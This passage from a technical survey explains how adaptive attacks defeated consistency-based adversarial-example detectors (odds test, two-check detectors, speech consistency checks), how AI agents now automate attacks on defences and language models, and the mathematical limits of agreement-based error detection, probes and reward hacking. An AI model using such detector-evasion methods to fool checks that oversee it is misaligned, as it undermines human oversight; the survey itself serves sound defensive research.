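| Attack that maximizes the loss | 40 | −25 | 15 |
| The same, averaged over noise | 40 | −33 | 7 |

The Carlini and Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that works, so it stops just past the decision boundary, where the classifier's label changes. The resulting image has an s₂ close to zero, but a little noise often moves it back across the boundary, so s₁ is large. Projected gradient descent instead keeps raising the loss for as long as it runs, which gives the wrong label an abnormally large lead. Averaging over noise improves s₁ but does not stop s₂ from growing. Requiring higher confidence in the wrong label, which had been enough to beat feature squeezing, would make s₂ even larger.

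### Matching the logits of an ordinary image

An ordinary photograph passes the test because both its confidence and its stability are normal, so Tramèr and colleagues copied one. They picked an unaltered image xₜ from another class and used projected gradient descent to minimize

‖z(x′) − z(xₜ)‖²

This makes the classifier's logits for the altered image resemble those for a real picture of the wrong class, such as a truck. The wrong label has the highest logit, but its margin over the other labels is no larger than it would be for a real truck.

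They ran the attack on the designers' own code, using CIFAR-10 and a limit of 8/255, where the claimed detection rate was 71.4%. The classifier was wrong every time, and the detector caught only 17% of the attacks when it used one source of noise. With ten sources it caught 10%, although this version had to classify thousands of noisy copies of each image. Ten tests give ten chances of a false alarm, so each has to be less sensitive to keep the overall false positive rate the same.

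The attack did this well without any noise in its loss, probably because confidence and stability are related. In logistic regression, a much simpler classifier, both depend directly on the distance to the decision boundary. Tramèr and colleagues then averaged the new loss over random noise to eliminate the remaining detections. The detection rate fell to 0%, below the rate at which the detector flags clean images. The detector's designers had also averaged over noise, but with a loss that kept increasing the wrong label's lead.

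Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019) had independently broken the detector with much the same idea in *Are Odds Really Odd?*. For each class, they averaged the logits of ordinary images, once without noise and once with it. Their attack changes an image so that its clean logits move towards the wrong class's clean average and its noisy logits move towards that class's noisy average. They also built a stronger detector, a small neural network trained on clean and noisy logits, which can learn to spot anomalies that the fixed formula misses.

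The table gives the share of attacks each detector caught at a 5% false positive rate. Noise size is measured on a pixel scale of −1 to 1, and every attack fooled the classifier more than 99% of the time.

| Noise size | Odds test: ordinary attack | Odds test: averaged over noise | Odds test: logit matching | Trained detector: ordinary attack | Trained detector: averaged over noise | Trained detector: logit matching |
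|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 55.4% | 51.8% | 0.9% | 99.4% | 99.6% | 0.0% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 48.8% | 2.2% | 100% | 93.5% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 98.4% | 69.2% | 0.0% | 99.7% | 81.6% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 98.6% | 88.2% | 0.0% | 99.0% | 92.0% | 0.1% |

The last row suggests that the odds test wasn't always measuring stability. Noise of size 10 pushes more than 90% of pixel values to the ends of their range, so very little of the picture remains. The test still caught 98.6% of ordinary attacks, probably because the wrong label had such a large lead before the noise was added.

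Hosseini and colleagues then trained a detector on their own logit-matching examples, and it caught 62.7% of such attacks. When they optimized directly against this new detector, it caught 1.7%. They then alternated between attacking the detector and retraining it on the results, and the final version caught 2.9% of new attacks. They concluded that logits can't reliably separate adversarial from ordinary images. Their evidence comes from one network and one dataset of small images, but the repeated retraining makes it unlikely that a badly chosen threshold or formula caused the failure.

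The odds test offers more protection if the attacker can't see the weights. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) tested attackers who label training images by querying the defended classifier, train a substitute on those labels, and attack the substitute. Against the strongest such attacker on CIFAR-10, the odds test raised the share of adversarial examples handled correctly by 31.9 percentage points. The average gain across attackers with different amounts of data was 19.3 points, but only 2.32 points on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing. The odds test gives no label to images it flags, so the attacker has less to train on. These attackers ran standard attacks on their substitutes and didn't try logit matching, so the gains would probably be smaller against a better-informed black-box attacker.

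### A detector with two opposed checks

Hu and colleagues (2019) designed "Turning a Weakness into a Strength" so that an attacker who satisfied one check would tend to fail another. The first check adds Gaussian noise and flags the image if the label probabilities change too much:

Σᵢ | f(x+δ)ᵢ − f(x)ᵢ | > τ₁

An adversarial example that the model misclassifies with high confidence would pass the noise check. The second check therefore runs an attack on the incoming image, counts the gradient steps needed to change its label, and flags the image if the count is above τ₂. Ordinary images barely react to random noise, but a deliberate attack can change their labels quickly, which is the weakness the paper's title refers to. An adversarial example deep inside the wrong class withstands noise but needs too many steps to change its label, and placing it just past the boundary to reduce the steps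 leaves it unable to withstand noise.

The designers' adaptive attack used a single loss, the sum of four terms. The first rewarded fooling the classifier, and the second rewarded stability under noise. The last two rewarded a large change in the classifier's output after a single gradient step towards either another label or the target. Only the first term had an adjustable weight. The last two had no usable gradient, so the designers substituted an approximation. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that gradient descent could satisfy all four terms at once, and suspected that the first would leave the others with almost no influence.

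They also noticed that, in the published results, one standard loss for fooling a classifier had succeeded 8.5% of the time and another more than 32%. The two usually give success rates within a few percentage points of each other. The difference came from how the code implemented projected gradient descent, which normally uses only the sign of the gradient, so that every step has the same size. This version used the gradient itself. When a classifier is very confident, the gradient of the first loss can be 100,000 times smaller than when it is unsure, so each step hardly changes the image.

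The detector's own step counter also used the gradient without taking its sign. The number of steps was meant to measure how far an image lay from the decision boundary, but an image could also need many steps because its gradient was small. The designers said they had left out the sign on purpose. Tramèr and colleagues thought the detector would probably have worked better with it.

Their attack avoids the combined loss altogether. It first makes a high-confidence adversarial image x′ with 100 ordinary steps, then looks for a suitable point on the straight line between x′ and the original x:

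x_α = α·x′ + (1 − α)·x

Trying 1,000 evenly spaced values of α took several minutes per image and sometimes missed the right one, which could be below 0.0001. A binary search was faster. If the midpoint is stable under noise but too far from the boundary, the search moves towards the original image. If the midpoint is close to the boundary but unstable, the search moves back towards x′. If the midpoint fails both checks, the attack restarts with a new x′.

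The attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of the attacks on either dataset. The search only needs to use the pass or fail result of each check, so the lack of a gradient through the detector doesn't prevent it. A useful detector has to accept ordinary photographs, which pass both checks, so an attacker can aim for the same combination of properties even though the checks conflict for the usual kinds of adversarial example.

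### A consistency check for speech

One of the thirteen defences protects speech recognition, where an attacker adds faint noise to a recording to make the software transcribe a sentence the attacker chose. The "temporal dependency" detector, by Yang and colleagues (2019), transcribes the whole recording and its first half separately. It flags the recording if the transcript of the first half doesn't match the beginning of the full transcript. It measures the mismatch by edit distance, the number of characters one would have to insert, delete or replace to make the two match, ignoring spaces. A harder version cuts the recording at a random point between 20% and 80% of its length.

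The designers had tried three adaptive attacks, one of them close to what Tramèr and colleagues considered correct. But these attacks sometimes failed even with no limit on distortion. An attacker with no such limit should always succeed, if only by drowning out the original recording, so something had to be wrong with the attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues couldn't tell what without the code.

They minimized the sum of two transcription losses:

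L( f(x′), t ) + L( f(x′_pre), t_pre )

Here t is the sentence the attacker wants, x′_pre is the opening part of the altered recording, and t_pre is the matching part of t. The attacker has to take t_pre from t and not from the current transcript of the whole recording, because that transcript is still wrong early in the search and the two losses would conflict. To deal with random cuts, the attack required a match at 25%, 50% and 75% of the recording at once, and this also worked for cuts in between.

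The attack produced the desired sentence and evaded the detector every time. Evading the detector raised the median distortion by about 12%, from 41 to 46 on a scale of 65,536 possible values. Tramèr and colleagues didn't test a stricter version that transcribes both halves separately and compares the joined result with the full transcript.

### Why the designers' own attacks fell short

Most of the work in the thirteen attacks was choosing a loss that rose only when the attack improved and finding out why earlier attempts had failed. None of the attacks needed a new optimization technique.

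Another warning sign is an adaptive attack that does little better than a static one. "Mixup inference", a defence that blends each input with other images and averages the classifier's outputs, was reported to achieve 63.4% accuracy against an attacker unaware of it and about 57% against an adaptive one. The adaptive attack handled the defence's randomness by generating several adversarial images, each with a method that worked poorly, and averaging them. When Tramèr and colleagues instead included the blending in every gradient step, accuracy fell to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% that the undefended classifier scored under attack.

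Randomness can also help the attacker. Another defence drew random samples to score each label, and the scores varied so much that it misclassified 5% to 10% of unaltered images on each run. An attacker could resubmit an image until the defence misclassified it. A noise detector that draws fresh noise for each query may have the same problem. If an adversarial image has an independent 10% chance of passing on each attempt, it has about an 88% chance of passing at least once in twenty attempts. Drawing more samples per query would reduce this risk but require more computation. Limiting repeated queries would also help.

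### Optimizing against one constraint at a time

An attack that uses the usual combined loss, which includes a weighted term for the detector, can fail because of what *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* calls perturbation waste. The attack may use its limited pixel changes to lower a detector score that is already low enough, while the classifier still gives the right label. A weight that works at the end of the search may also be wrong at the beginning.

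The paper's selective attack drops the weight. At each step, it works on the classifier until the image has the target label, and on the detector after that. This can still waste effort when a step against one makes things worse with the other. The orthogonal attack therefore removes the part of each step that would affect the other constraint. If a is the classifier's gradient and b the detector's, the attack replaces a with

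u = a − ( (a·b) / (b·b) ) b

Suppose an image has only two pixels, with a = (3, 4) and b = (−1, 0), so only the first pixel affects the detector. The formula gives u = (0, 4), so the attack changes only the second pixel and, for a small enough step, leaves the detector's score unchanged. On steps that target the detector, a and b swap roles.

The two new attacks targeted four detectors that nobody had previously broken. One of these, the sensitivity inconsistency detector, is a consistency detector. It passes the image through a wavelet transform, which separates coarse patterns from fine detail, gives the result to a second classifier, and compares the two classifiers' label predictions. The other three look for patterns planted during training (honeypot), unusual activity inside the network (dense layer analysis) or unnatural relations between neighbouring pixels (steganalysis). An attack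 succeeded only if it made the classifier assign a randomly chosen wrong label and the detector did not flag the image. The table shows the result of the better attack in each case.

| Detector | Success reported by designers | New attack: pixel limit 0.01, 5% false positives | New attack: pixel limit 0.031, 5% false positives | New attack: pixel limit 0.031, 50% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
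| Sensitivity inconsistency | at most 9% | 93% | 100% | 98% |
| Honeypot | 2% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Dense layer analysis | at most 13% | 83% | 100% | 87% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | 99% | 100% | 62% |

At the usual limit of 8/255 (0.031), all four classifiers fell to 0% accuracy with a 0% detection rate. The attack on the consistency detector succeeded 98% of the time even if the defender rejected half of all ordinary images. The steganalysis result is less direct, because the attackers rebuilt that detector with a different final stage and used a smooth approximation to attack it. The orthogonal version of the attack was not always better than the selective version. Against dense layer analysis at the smaller limit, the orthogonal version succeeded 37% of the time, compared with 83% for the selective version.

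Some later designers have argued that an adaptive attack would require too many computing resources. Zhou and Patel (2022), in *On Trace of PGD-Like Adversarial Attacks*, flag an image when the classifier's gradients at nearby points are unusually similar, so they treat agreement as the warning sign. They calculate that evading the method by gradient descent would require matrices of 84.4 gigabytes each for a typical ImageNet picture. This probably overstates the difficulty, because gradient descent needs only the product of such a matrix with a vector, which standard software can compute without storing the matrix. Zhou and Patel also acknowledge that other types of attack, such as Carlini and Wagner's, don't leave the trace they look for. They present the method as a way to study particular attacks, not as a general defence.

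### Robustly trained classifiers

All of these attacks on noise detectors used classifiers that are easy to fool. Adversarial training, which generates attacks during training and teaches the classifier to label them correctly, makes a classifier harder to fool. It also makes it difficult to give an image the logits of a picture from another class, so Tramèr and colleagues expected logit matching to fail if the odds test were paired with an adversarially trained classifier. They left that experiment to others and suggested that a better attack might put the confidence term directly into the loss.

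The objection seems right about logit matching, but the attacker doesn't need an exact match, only a wrong label with ordinary confidence and stability. Robust classifiers still give many wrong labels under attack. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists ten robustly trained CIFAR-10 classifiers that keep between 43.21% and 70.69% accuracy under attack at 8/255, so even the best is wrong on about 29% of attacked images, including some it would get wrong without an attack. The odds test might catch many of these errors, but it might also do worse than before, because a classifier trained to ignore small changes may be stable under noise even when its label is wrong.

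The closest experiment concerns a defence that trains its detectors against attacks. Each label has its own detector, which judges whether the image belongs to that class. Tramèr and colleagues initially expected the defence to withstand attack, but then noticed that the designers' attack raised the scores of the detectors for all the wrong labels, although an attacker needs a high score from only one. By targeting each wrong label in turn, they cut accuracy under attack from 30% to 11% for one version and from 55% to 37% for another, at a 5% false positive rate. Doubling the number of steps and adding ten restarts lowered accuracy by only about one more percentage point, so they thought a much stronger attack unlikely.

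Unlike the noise checks, adversarial training left some real resistance. But the combination's 37% was lower than ordinary adversarial training achieves without any detectors. Anyone who pairs the odds test with a robust classifier would also need to measure the classifier alone to find out whether the test adds anything.

Retraining only the detector has produced more hopeful results. In *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024) trained detectors on images optimized to fool both the classifier and the detector, using the selective and orthogonal methods. Across three datasets and six detector designs, they report much better detection of adaptive attacks and no loss of accuracy on ordinary images. These results don't necessarily conflict with the 2.9% that Hosseini and colleagues got after repeated retraining, because that detector used only logits, while these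 use the image itself. For the same reason, the results support training detectors against attacks more than they support measuring consistency.

### Can software design the attack?

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". One reason was that someone can always build a weak defence that stops any particular attack, so no fixed set of attacks can be a sufficient test. They had evidence from AutoAttack, the leading automated tool at the time, which had been run on four of the defences they attacked. On two of these, it only partly succeeded, while their own attacks succeeded completely. It also couldn't be applied directly to detectors. Computers already did the searching, but Nasr and colleagues describe the best method for image defences as a person writing some code and then running it.

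Language models can now do part of an attacker's job. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents the paper and code for an image defence and asked for adversarial images that beat it. The benchmark has 51 working implementations of defences from published research and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. In the first version, from March 2025, the best agent broke 21% of the research defences. The July conference version (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reported 37% for a combination of agents, and 87% for the simplified defences. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the research defences, compared with 13% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

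Researchers had already published attacks on some of these defences, and the models might have seen those attacks in training. In the first version, however, giving an agent the relevant attack paper hardly improved its results. The agents seem to have struggled more with messy research code than with the principle of the attack, since they did far better on the tidy versions.

In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents designed algorithms for attacking language models, mostly by recombining and tuning existing methods. These algorithms outperformed more than 30 published ones. However, the researchers had already chosen the loss, and choosing the loss was the hard part of attacking the detectors in this section.

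The 2020 claim still holds for tools that run a fixed list of attacks, but not for software in general. Agents have read about unfamiliar defences and broken more than a third of them without a person designing each attack. These figures cover image defences of every kind, so the rate for consistency detectors could be higher or lower. The agents also used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models would probably break more.

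## Mathematical limits: what agreement alone cannot show

The attacks on image detectors defeated particular designs, and a better design might have survived them. Other limits follow from the kind of information a detector uses, so they apply to every detector that relies on the same kind. Each limit depends on assumptions, and a detector can escape it by violating one of them.

### Two questions with the same spread of answers

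Suppose a model answers two questions about when a bridge opened. For the first bridge it says 1932 in 95% of samples and 1930 in the rest, and 1932 is right. For the second it says 1934 in 95% of samples and 1937 in the rest, and 1937 is right. The entropy is the same for both:

H = −(0.95 ln 0.95 + 0.05 ln 0.05) ≈ 0.20

A detector that draws ten answers gets a noisy estimate of this number. All ten answers match about 60% of the time, and exactly nine match about 32% of the time. Both results pass at a threshold of 0.5, while an eight-to-two split gives just over 0.50 and fails. The detector therefore flags each question about 9% of the time. Drawing 100 answers is slightly worse, because the estimate settles near 0.20 for both questions and the wrong answer passes almost every time. A lower threshold would catch more wrong answers about the second bridge, but it would reject just as many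 right ones about the first.

The argument assumes that the detector has access only to the model's answers, that it uses only the number of answers in each group and not what they say, and that the two questions produce groups of the same relative sizes. The scores for the two questions then follow the same distribution, so no formula can separate them. On a test set made up entirely of such pairs, the AUROC would be 0.5. This limit exists even without an attacker, but an attacker could try to exploit it by making the model repeat a wrong answer as consistently as a right one.

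*SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) proves a related theorem about detectors that check whether a model's written reasoning actually produced its answer. These detectors alter the reasoning or the question and record how the answer changes. No detector restricted to those responses can distinguish a model that relies on its reasoning from one that merely writes it alongside the answer if both respond identically to every alteration. In the experiments, more than 80% of the detectors' instability came from random variation between seeds. Combining four seeds made a detector almost as stable as one trained specially for stability, but this kind of averaging only removes noise.

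The argument's practical importance depends on how often the third premise holds. If 95% of the answers a model gave with 95% probability were right, right answers would outnumber wrong ones by nineteen to one, and the detector would miss few errors. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95. For the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B, 4,133 of these answers were right and 1,366, about one in four, were wrong. When they drew ten more samples for each confident error made by instruction-tuned models, the same false name recurred for 68.4% of the errors.

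An agreement check was also tested on equal numbers of confident right and confident wrong answers. With five samples, it removed 6.3% of the errors for Mistral-7B and 1.5% for Qwen3-8B, while keeping at least 99% of the right answers. Ordinary decoding without any check had already removed 3.7% and 0.5%, respectively.

### Information that would tell them apart

Using a second model can make the first premise false. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that, even among the 5% of answers that varied least between samples, other models disagreed more with wrong answers than with right ones. This helps only if the other models don't share the error, and an attacker may be able to find inputs that mislead all of them.

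A model's internal states can also differ when its answers agree. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions. Average semantic entropy was 0.060 for right answers and 0.115 for wrong ones. The difference was in the expected direction but too small to be very useful, with an AUROC of 0.58. Probes of the internal states scored between 0.77 and 0.92.

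Labelled errors also help in theory. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) models a detector that sees more and more examples and must eventually settle on the right verdict about a model's outputs. If the detector sees only true statements, the task is as hard as identifying an unknown language from correct sentences alone, which is impossible for many collections of languages. If it also sees false statements labelled as false, detection is always possible, though the theorem puts no limit on how many examples the detector may need.

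Disagreement can be ambiguous too. A forecaster who gives a coin a 50% chance of heads may know that the coin is fair, or may know that it is biased but not in which direction. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, separate these cases by training a model on pairs of independent true outcomes and letting it see the first when it predicts the second. For a fair coin, seeing heads once changes nothing. Now suppose the coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, with both equally likely. The chance of two heads is then 0.41, so seeing one raises the chance of another from 0.50 to 0.82. Their measure multiplies the original probability by the increase:

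0.50 × (0.82 − 0.50) = 0.16

This equals the average squared error of the 50% forecast, since the true probability is always 0.4 away from that forecast. The result requires the model to be calibrated on pairs, meaning its predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies.

The method can distinguish harmless variety from ignorance, but it doesn't solve the problem of the bridges. When a question has only one right answer, the two training answers are always the same, so a model given the first will repeat it. The measure is then 0.95 × (1 − 0.95), or 0.0475, for both bridges.

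### Consistency as a substitute for labels

A probe of internal states can escape the first argument, but someone normally has to train it on answers labelled right or wrong. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), by Burns and colleagues, proposed training it on consistency instead. The method, contrast-consistent search, writes each yes-or-no question in two ways, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It records the model's hidden state for each and normalizes the "Yes" and "No" groups separately, so that the probe can't easily rely on the last word. A linear probe then gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimizes

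(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second keeps the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything, which would also meet that condition. Burns and colleagues argued that few features of a language model other than truth would satisfy such conditions.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy them perfectly. Let h be 1 for questions that have the feature and 0 for the rest, and set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms vanish. The feature could even be whether the question has an even number of letters:

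| Question | Letters | Right answer | Truth probe: p⁺, p⁻ | Letter probe: p⁺, p⁻ | Loss of each probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 14 | Yes | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Is Paris in Spain? | 14 | No | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Is Rome in Italy? | 13 | Yes | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |

A second theorem covers probes with imperfect scores. Suppose a probe gives p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, which means "yes". Subtracting both from 1 gives 0.1 and 0.8, which means "no". The sum misses 1 by 0.1 in both cases, so the consistency term is unchanged. The confidence term is also unchanged if it is corrected to treat probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike. Flipping the answers to chosen questions in this way can therefore turn any probe into any other classifier without changing the loss.

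The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training will find them or that a linear function of the hidden states can express them. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly on the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. They first added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts asking whether a film review was positive. The probes classified the reviews well with ordinary prompts, but their accuracy fell to 50% with the added words, and many of the consistency-trained probes instead identified the added word every time.

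In a more realistic version, the prompt described an expert called Alice and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of each review. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues point out that the probes may only have been detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice. In another experiment, example answers showed that Alice, an anti-capitalist, always gave the wrong topic for texts about companies. Almost half of the consistency-trained probes gave Alice's wrong answer for new company texts but did well on other topics. The probes differed only in their random starting values.

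Logistic regression trained on labels did well in all the experiments, so the hidden states contained the right answers, but consistency didn't pick them out. A simple method that finds the direction in which the hidden states vary most, and ignores consistency, agreed with the consistency-trained probes more often than their accuracies alone would predict. This suggests that both found whatever feature was most prominent.

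More consistency conditions might rule out "Banana", but Farquhar, Varma and colleagues expect a harder problem to remain. A language model may represent the beliefs of many people and groups, and each set of beliefs can be consistent. Burns has suggested that such features would be few enough to list and check. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues disagree, because training a model to predict internet text would reward it for representing many points of view.

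### When coherence does find the truth

Later methods look for labels that fit together across a whole dataset. According to *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), several of these methods have matched training on correct labels. The paper explains this by treating coherence as a preference for answers that are jointly probable under the pretrained model. It proves that this kind of self-improvement succeeds when the model's prior approximates the process that generated the data well. The theorem about probes still holds, but here the preference for truth comes from the pretrained model rather than from consistency.

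A coherence method's preference for prominent features can lead it away from the intended one. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. A coherence method did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model's concept of a good poem favoured the sun. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested whether methods could label political statements by factual correctness. All but one produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. An attacker who can change the weights can also change which features are prominent.

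Training on a consistency score also raises the problem of when a reward for agreement can stand in for a reward for accuracy. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two rewards hackable if some change in behaviour raises one while lowering the other. They proved that, if a system may choose its actions with any probabilities, two rewards are always hackable unless they rank all behaviours identically or one of them never varies. The theorem covers rewards for individual actions, and an agreement reward also depends on the model's other answers, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply. Agreement and accuracy still meet the definition of hackable, because replacing a model that is right 60% of the time with one that always gives the same wrong answer raises agreement and lowers accuracy. Meeting the definition doesn't show that training would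 make this change.

### From a strong detector to a strong classifier

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, by Florian Tramèr, gives a different kind of limit for images, one that makes strong detection surprising rather than impossible. A detector is robust on an image at distance ε if it accepts the original with the right label and, for every altered version within ε, either rejects it or labels it correctly. Tramèr showed how to turn such a detector into a classifier that labels every altered version within ε/2 correctly, without rejecting any.

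The classifier first runs the detector on the image it receives, which may have been altered by up to ε/2 from the original. If the detector accepts the image, the classifier uses the detector's label. Otherwise, it searches all images within ε/2 of the received one until it finds one that the detector accepts, and uses that label. The search always succeeds because the original is within ε/2 and the detector accepts it. Any image it finds is within ε/2 of the received image and therefore within ε of the original, where the detector never accepts a wrong label. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

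A detector that handles 90% of images at a limit of 8/255 per pixel thus implies a classifier that handles 90% at 4/255. When Tramèr wrote, the best known classifier managed about 79% on CIFAR-10 without extra training data. Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied a classifier far better than any that existed. Three consistency detectors from the earlier experiments were among the 14:

| Detector | Images | Distance ε | Implied accuracy at ε/2 | Best known classifier at ε/2 |
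|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | 1.0 (L2) | at least 67% | 54% |
| Dropout | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 (L2) | at least 43% | 36% |
| Odds test | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel | at least 66% | 79% |

The odds test passes this check, but logit matching later defeated it completely. So although a suspiciously high figure is a warning, a modest figure may also be wrong.

The search makes the classifier too slow to use, because with 3,072 pixel values and nine possible levels for each, a limit of 4/255 allows up to about 10²⁹³¹ images. A robust classifier this slow is not absurd in itself, so the proof leaves open the possibility that detection is easier than robust classification in practice. Tramèr replies that nobody knows how to use extra computation to make classifiers more robust. The evidence suggests that classifiers lack training data, and the construction uses no more data than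 the detector did. If someone found a way to make classifiers more robust with extra computation, strong detection claims would become less suspicious.

Proven results match the theorem well. One classifier is proven to label 39% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under any change of up to 4/255, and a detector has a similar guarantee for 37% of images at 8/255.

The reduction also works in reverse, and it produces a consistency detector. The detector uses a classifier that is robust at ε/2 and rejects an image if any other image within ε/2 gets a different label. If it accepted an altered image with a wrong label, every image within ε/2 of that one would have the same wrong label, including one halfway back to the original. This can't happen, because the classifier is robust at that distance from the original. However, the detector also rejects ordinary images close to a boundary. If small changes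 could almost always fool the classifier, the detector would reject nearly everything. The noise detectors avoided this by trying a few random changes instead of all of them.

### Why random noise misses what a gradient finds

The difference between trying all changes and trying random ones is enormous in high dimensions. Consider a linear classifier with two labels, so that a flat boundary separates them. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can change the label, and that part has standard deviation σ however many pixels there are. If the boundary is at distance d, the noise crosses it with probability

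P(crossing) = Φ(−d/σ)

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, give an example with σ = 0.1 and a crossing rate of 1%, which puts the boundary at a distance of 0.23. In a CIFAR-10 image, the noise has a typical length of 0.1 × √3072, or 5.54. The noise thus moves the image about 24 times as far as necessary and still misses the boundary 99 times out of 100, because nearly all of the movement runs parallel to it. A gradient points straight at the boundary, so a single calculation finds the shortest way across.

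The same numbers help explain why noise detectors caught simple attacks and missed better ones. If an attack moves the photograph by 0.23 and stops just past the boundary, noise restores the right label about half the time. If the attack goes 0.1 further, noise restores the right label 16% of the time. At 0.23 past the boundary, noise restores it 1% of the time, so the wrong label is as stable as the right one was on the original photograph. The attack has then moved the photograph by 0.46 in total, a twelfth of the length of the noise.

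Ford and colleagues found that ordinary networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet came close to the linear prediction, even though real classifiers have curved boundaries. They also apply a classical inequality that holds for error regions of any shape. It implies that if a classifier gets at least 1% of noisy copies wrong at σ = 0.1, then at least half of the noisy copies a detector uses for its check are themselves within 0.23 of an error.

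Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, consider random changes of any length up to δ when a flat boundary lies at distance ε. In n dimensions, the chance of crossing is at most

½ (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2)

If the decision boundary near a CIFAR-10 image were flat, a random change up to ten times as long as the distance to the boundary would have about a one in ten million chance of crossing it. Researchers trained networks to distinguish pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and found that small deliberate changes fooled them on about 90% of test images. They then tried 2,000 random changes of different sizes on each of the images where a deliberate change had worked. Random changes up to twice as long as the deliberate one fooled the network at least once on 0.17% of these images, and changes up to five times as long did so on 2.57%.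 At up to ten times the length, the figure was 40.57%, far more than a flat boundary would allow, probably because real boundaries curve and the attack hadn't always found the shortest route. On ImageNet, whose images have many more pixels, even random changes ten times as long fooled two standard networks on only 2.5% and 1.4% of the images vulnerable to deliberate changes.

The gap closes if typical images lie almost on the boundary, because noise then often crosses it, but such a classifier would be too unstable to use. A detector can also use a gradient to search for the harmful direction instead of relying on chance. The detector by Hu and colleagues did this with its step counter, but attackers still beat it.

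### What carries over to text

The argument about the two bridges applies unchanged to language models because it compares distributions of answers and doesn't require a distance between questions. The theorem about truth probes is directly about language models and doesn't require a distance either.

Tramèr's reduction needs a limit on how far an attacker can change the input, measured by a distance that obeys the triangle inequality (a detour is never shorter than the direct route). Edit distance between texts qualifies. A detector that withstood any ten-character change to a prompt would therefore imply that there is a slow classifier that withstands any five-character change. But someone writing a jailbreak can usually replace the whole prompt, so a limit of this kind doesn't describe the threat. The reduction also assumes that changes within the limit leave the right label the same,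 but adding the word "not" to a question can reverse its answer.

The geometry depends even more on the setting, because it requires inputs that can change by small amounts in thousands of independent directions. Words can't change this way, but the internal vectors that represent them can, and so can a model's weights. The formulas could therefore apply to a detector that adds noise to those vectors or weights, if the boundary near them is roughly flat. They don't apply to a detector that samples several answers to an unchanged prompt, because the only randomness is in how the model generates each answer. For detectors that reword the prompt at random, the formulas are only a loose analogy. A hundred harmless rewordings are weak evidence that no harmful one exists, since an attacker searches for a harmful wording instead of drawing one by chance, but the exponential bound can't be used to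 estimate how rare harmful wordings are.

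## Mathematical guarantees: voting schemes proved to resist a bounded attacker

Some schemes that compare perturbed runs provably resist adaptive attacks. The proof, called a certificate, shows that no attack within a stated limit can change a given output. The limit might be the total change to an image, the size of a sticker, or one forged web page among ten. The proof covers every attack within that limit, including attacks by someone who knows the weights and the defence, so nobody has to guess which attack is strongest.

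Most of these schemes run the model on many altered versions of the input and treat the results as votes. Their designers calculate the maximum number of votes an attacker could change with a given budget, and the scheme certifies an output only if the winner's lead is too large for that attacker to overturn. The image detectors that were broken either had no such maximum, or their designers never compared it with the attacker's budget.

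### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turn any image classifier f into a new classifier g. The new one adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, repeats this many times, and returns the label that f gives most often. Let p_A be the probability of the leading label under noise and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Then g gives the same label to every image whose L2 distance from the original is less than

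R = (σ/2) ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.99 and p_B is 0.01, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are about 2.33 and −2.33, and R is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

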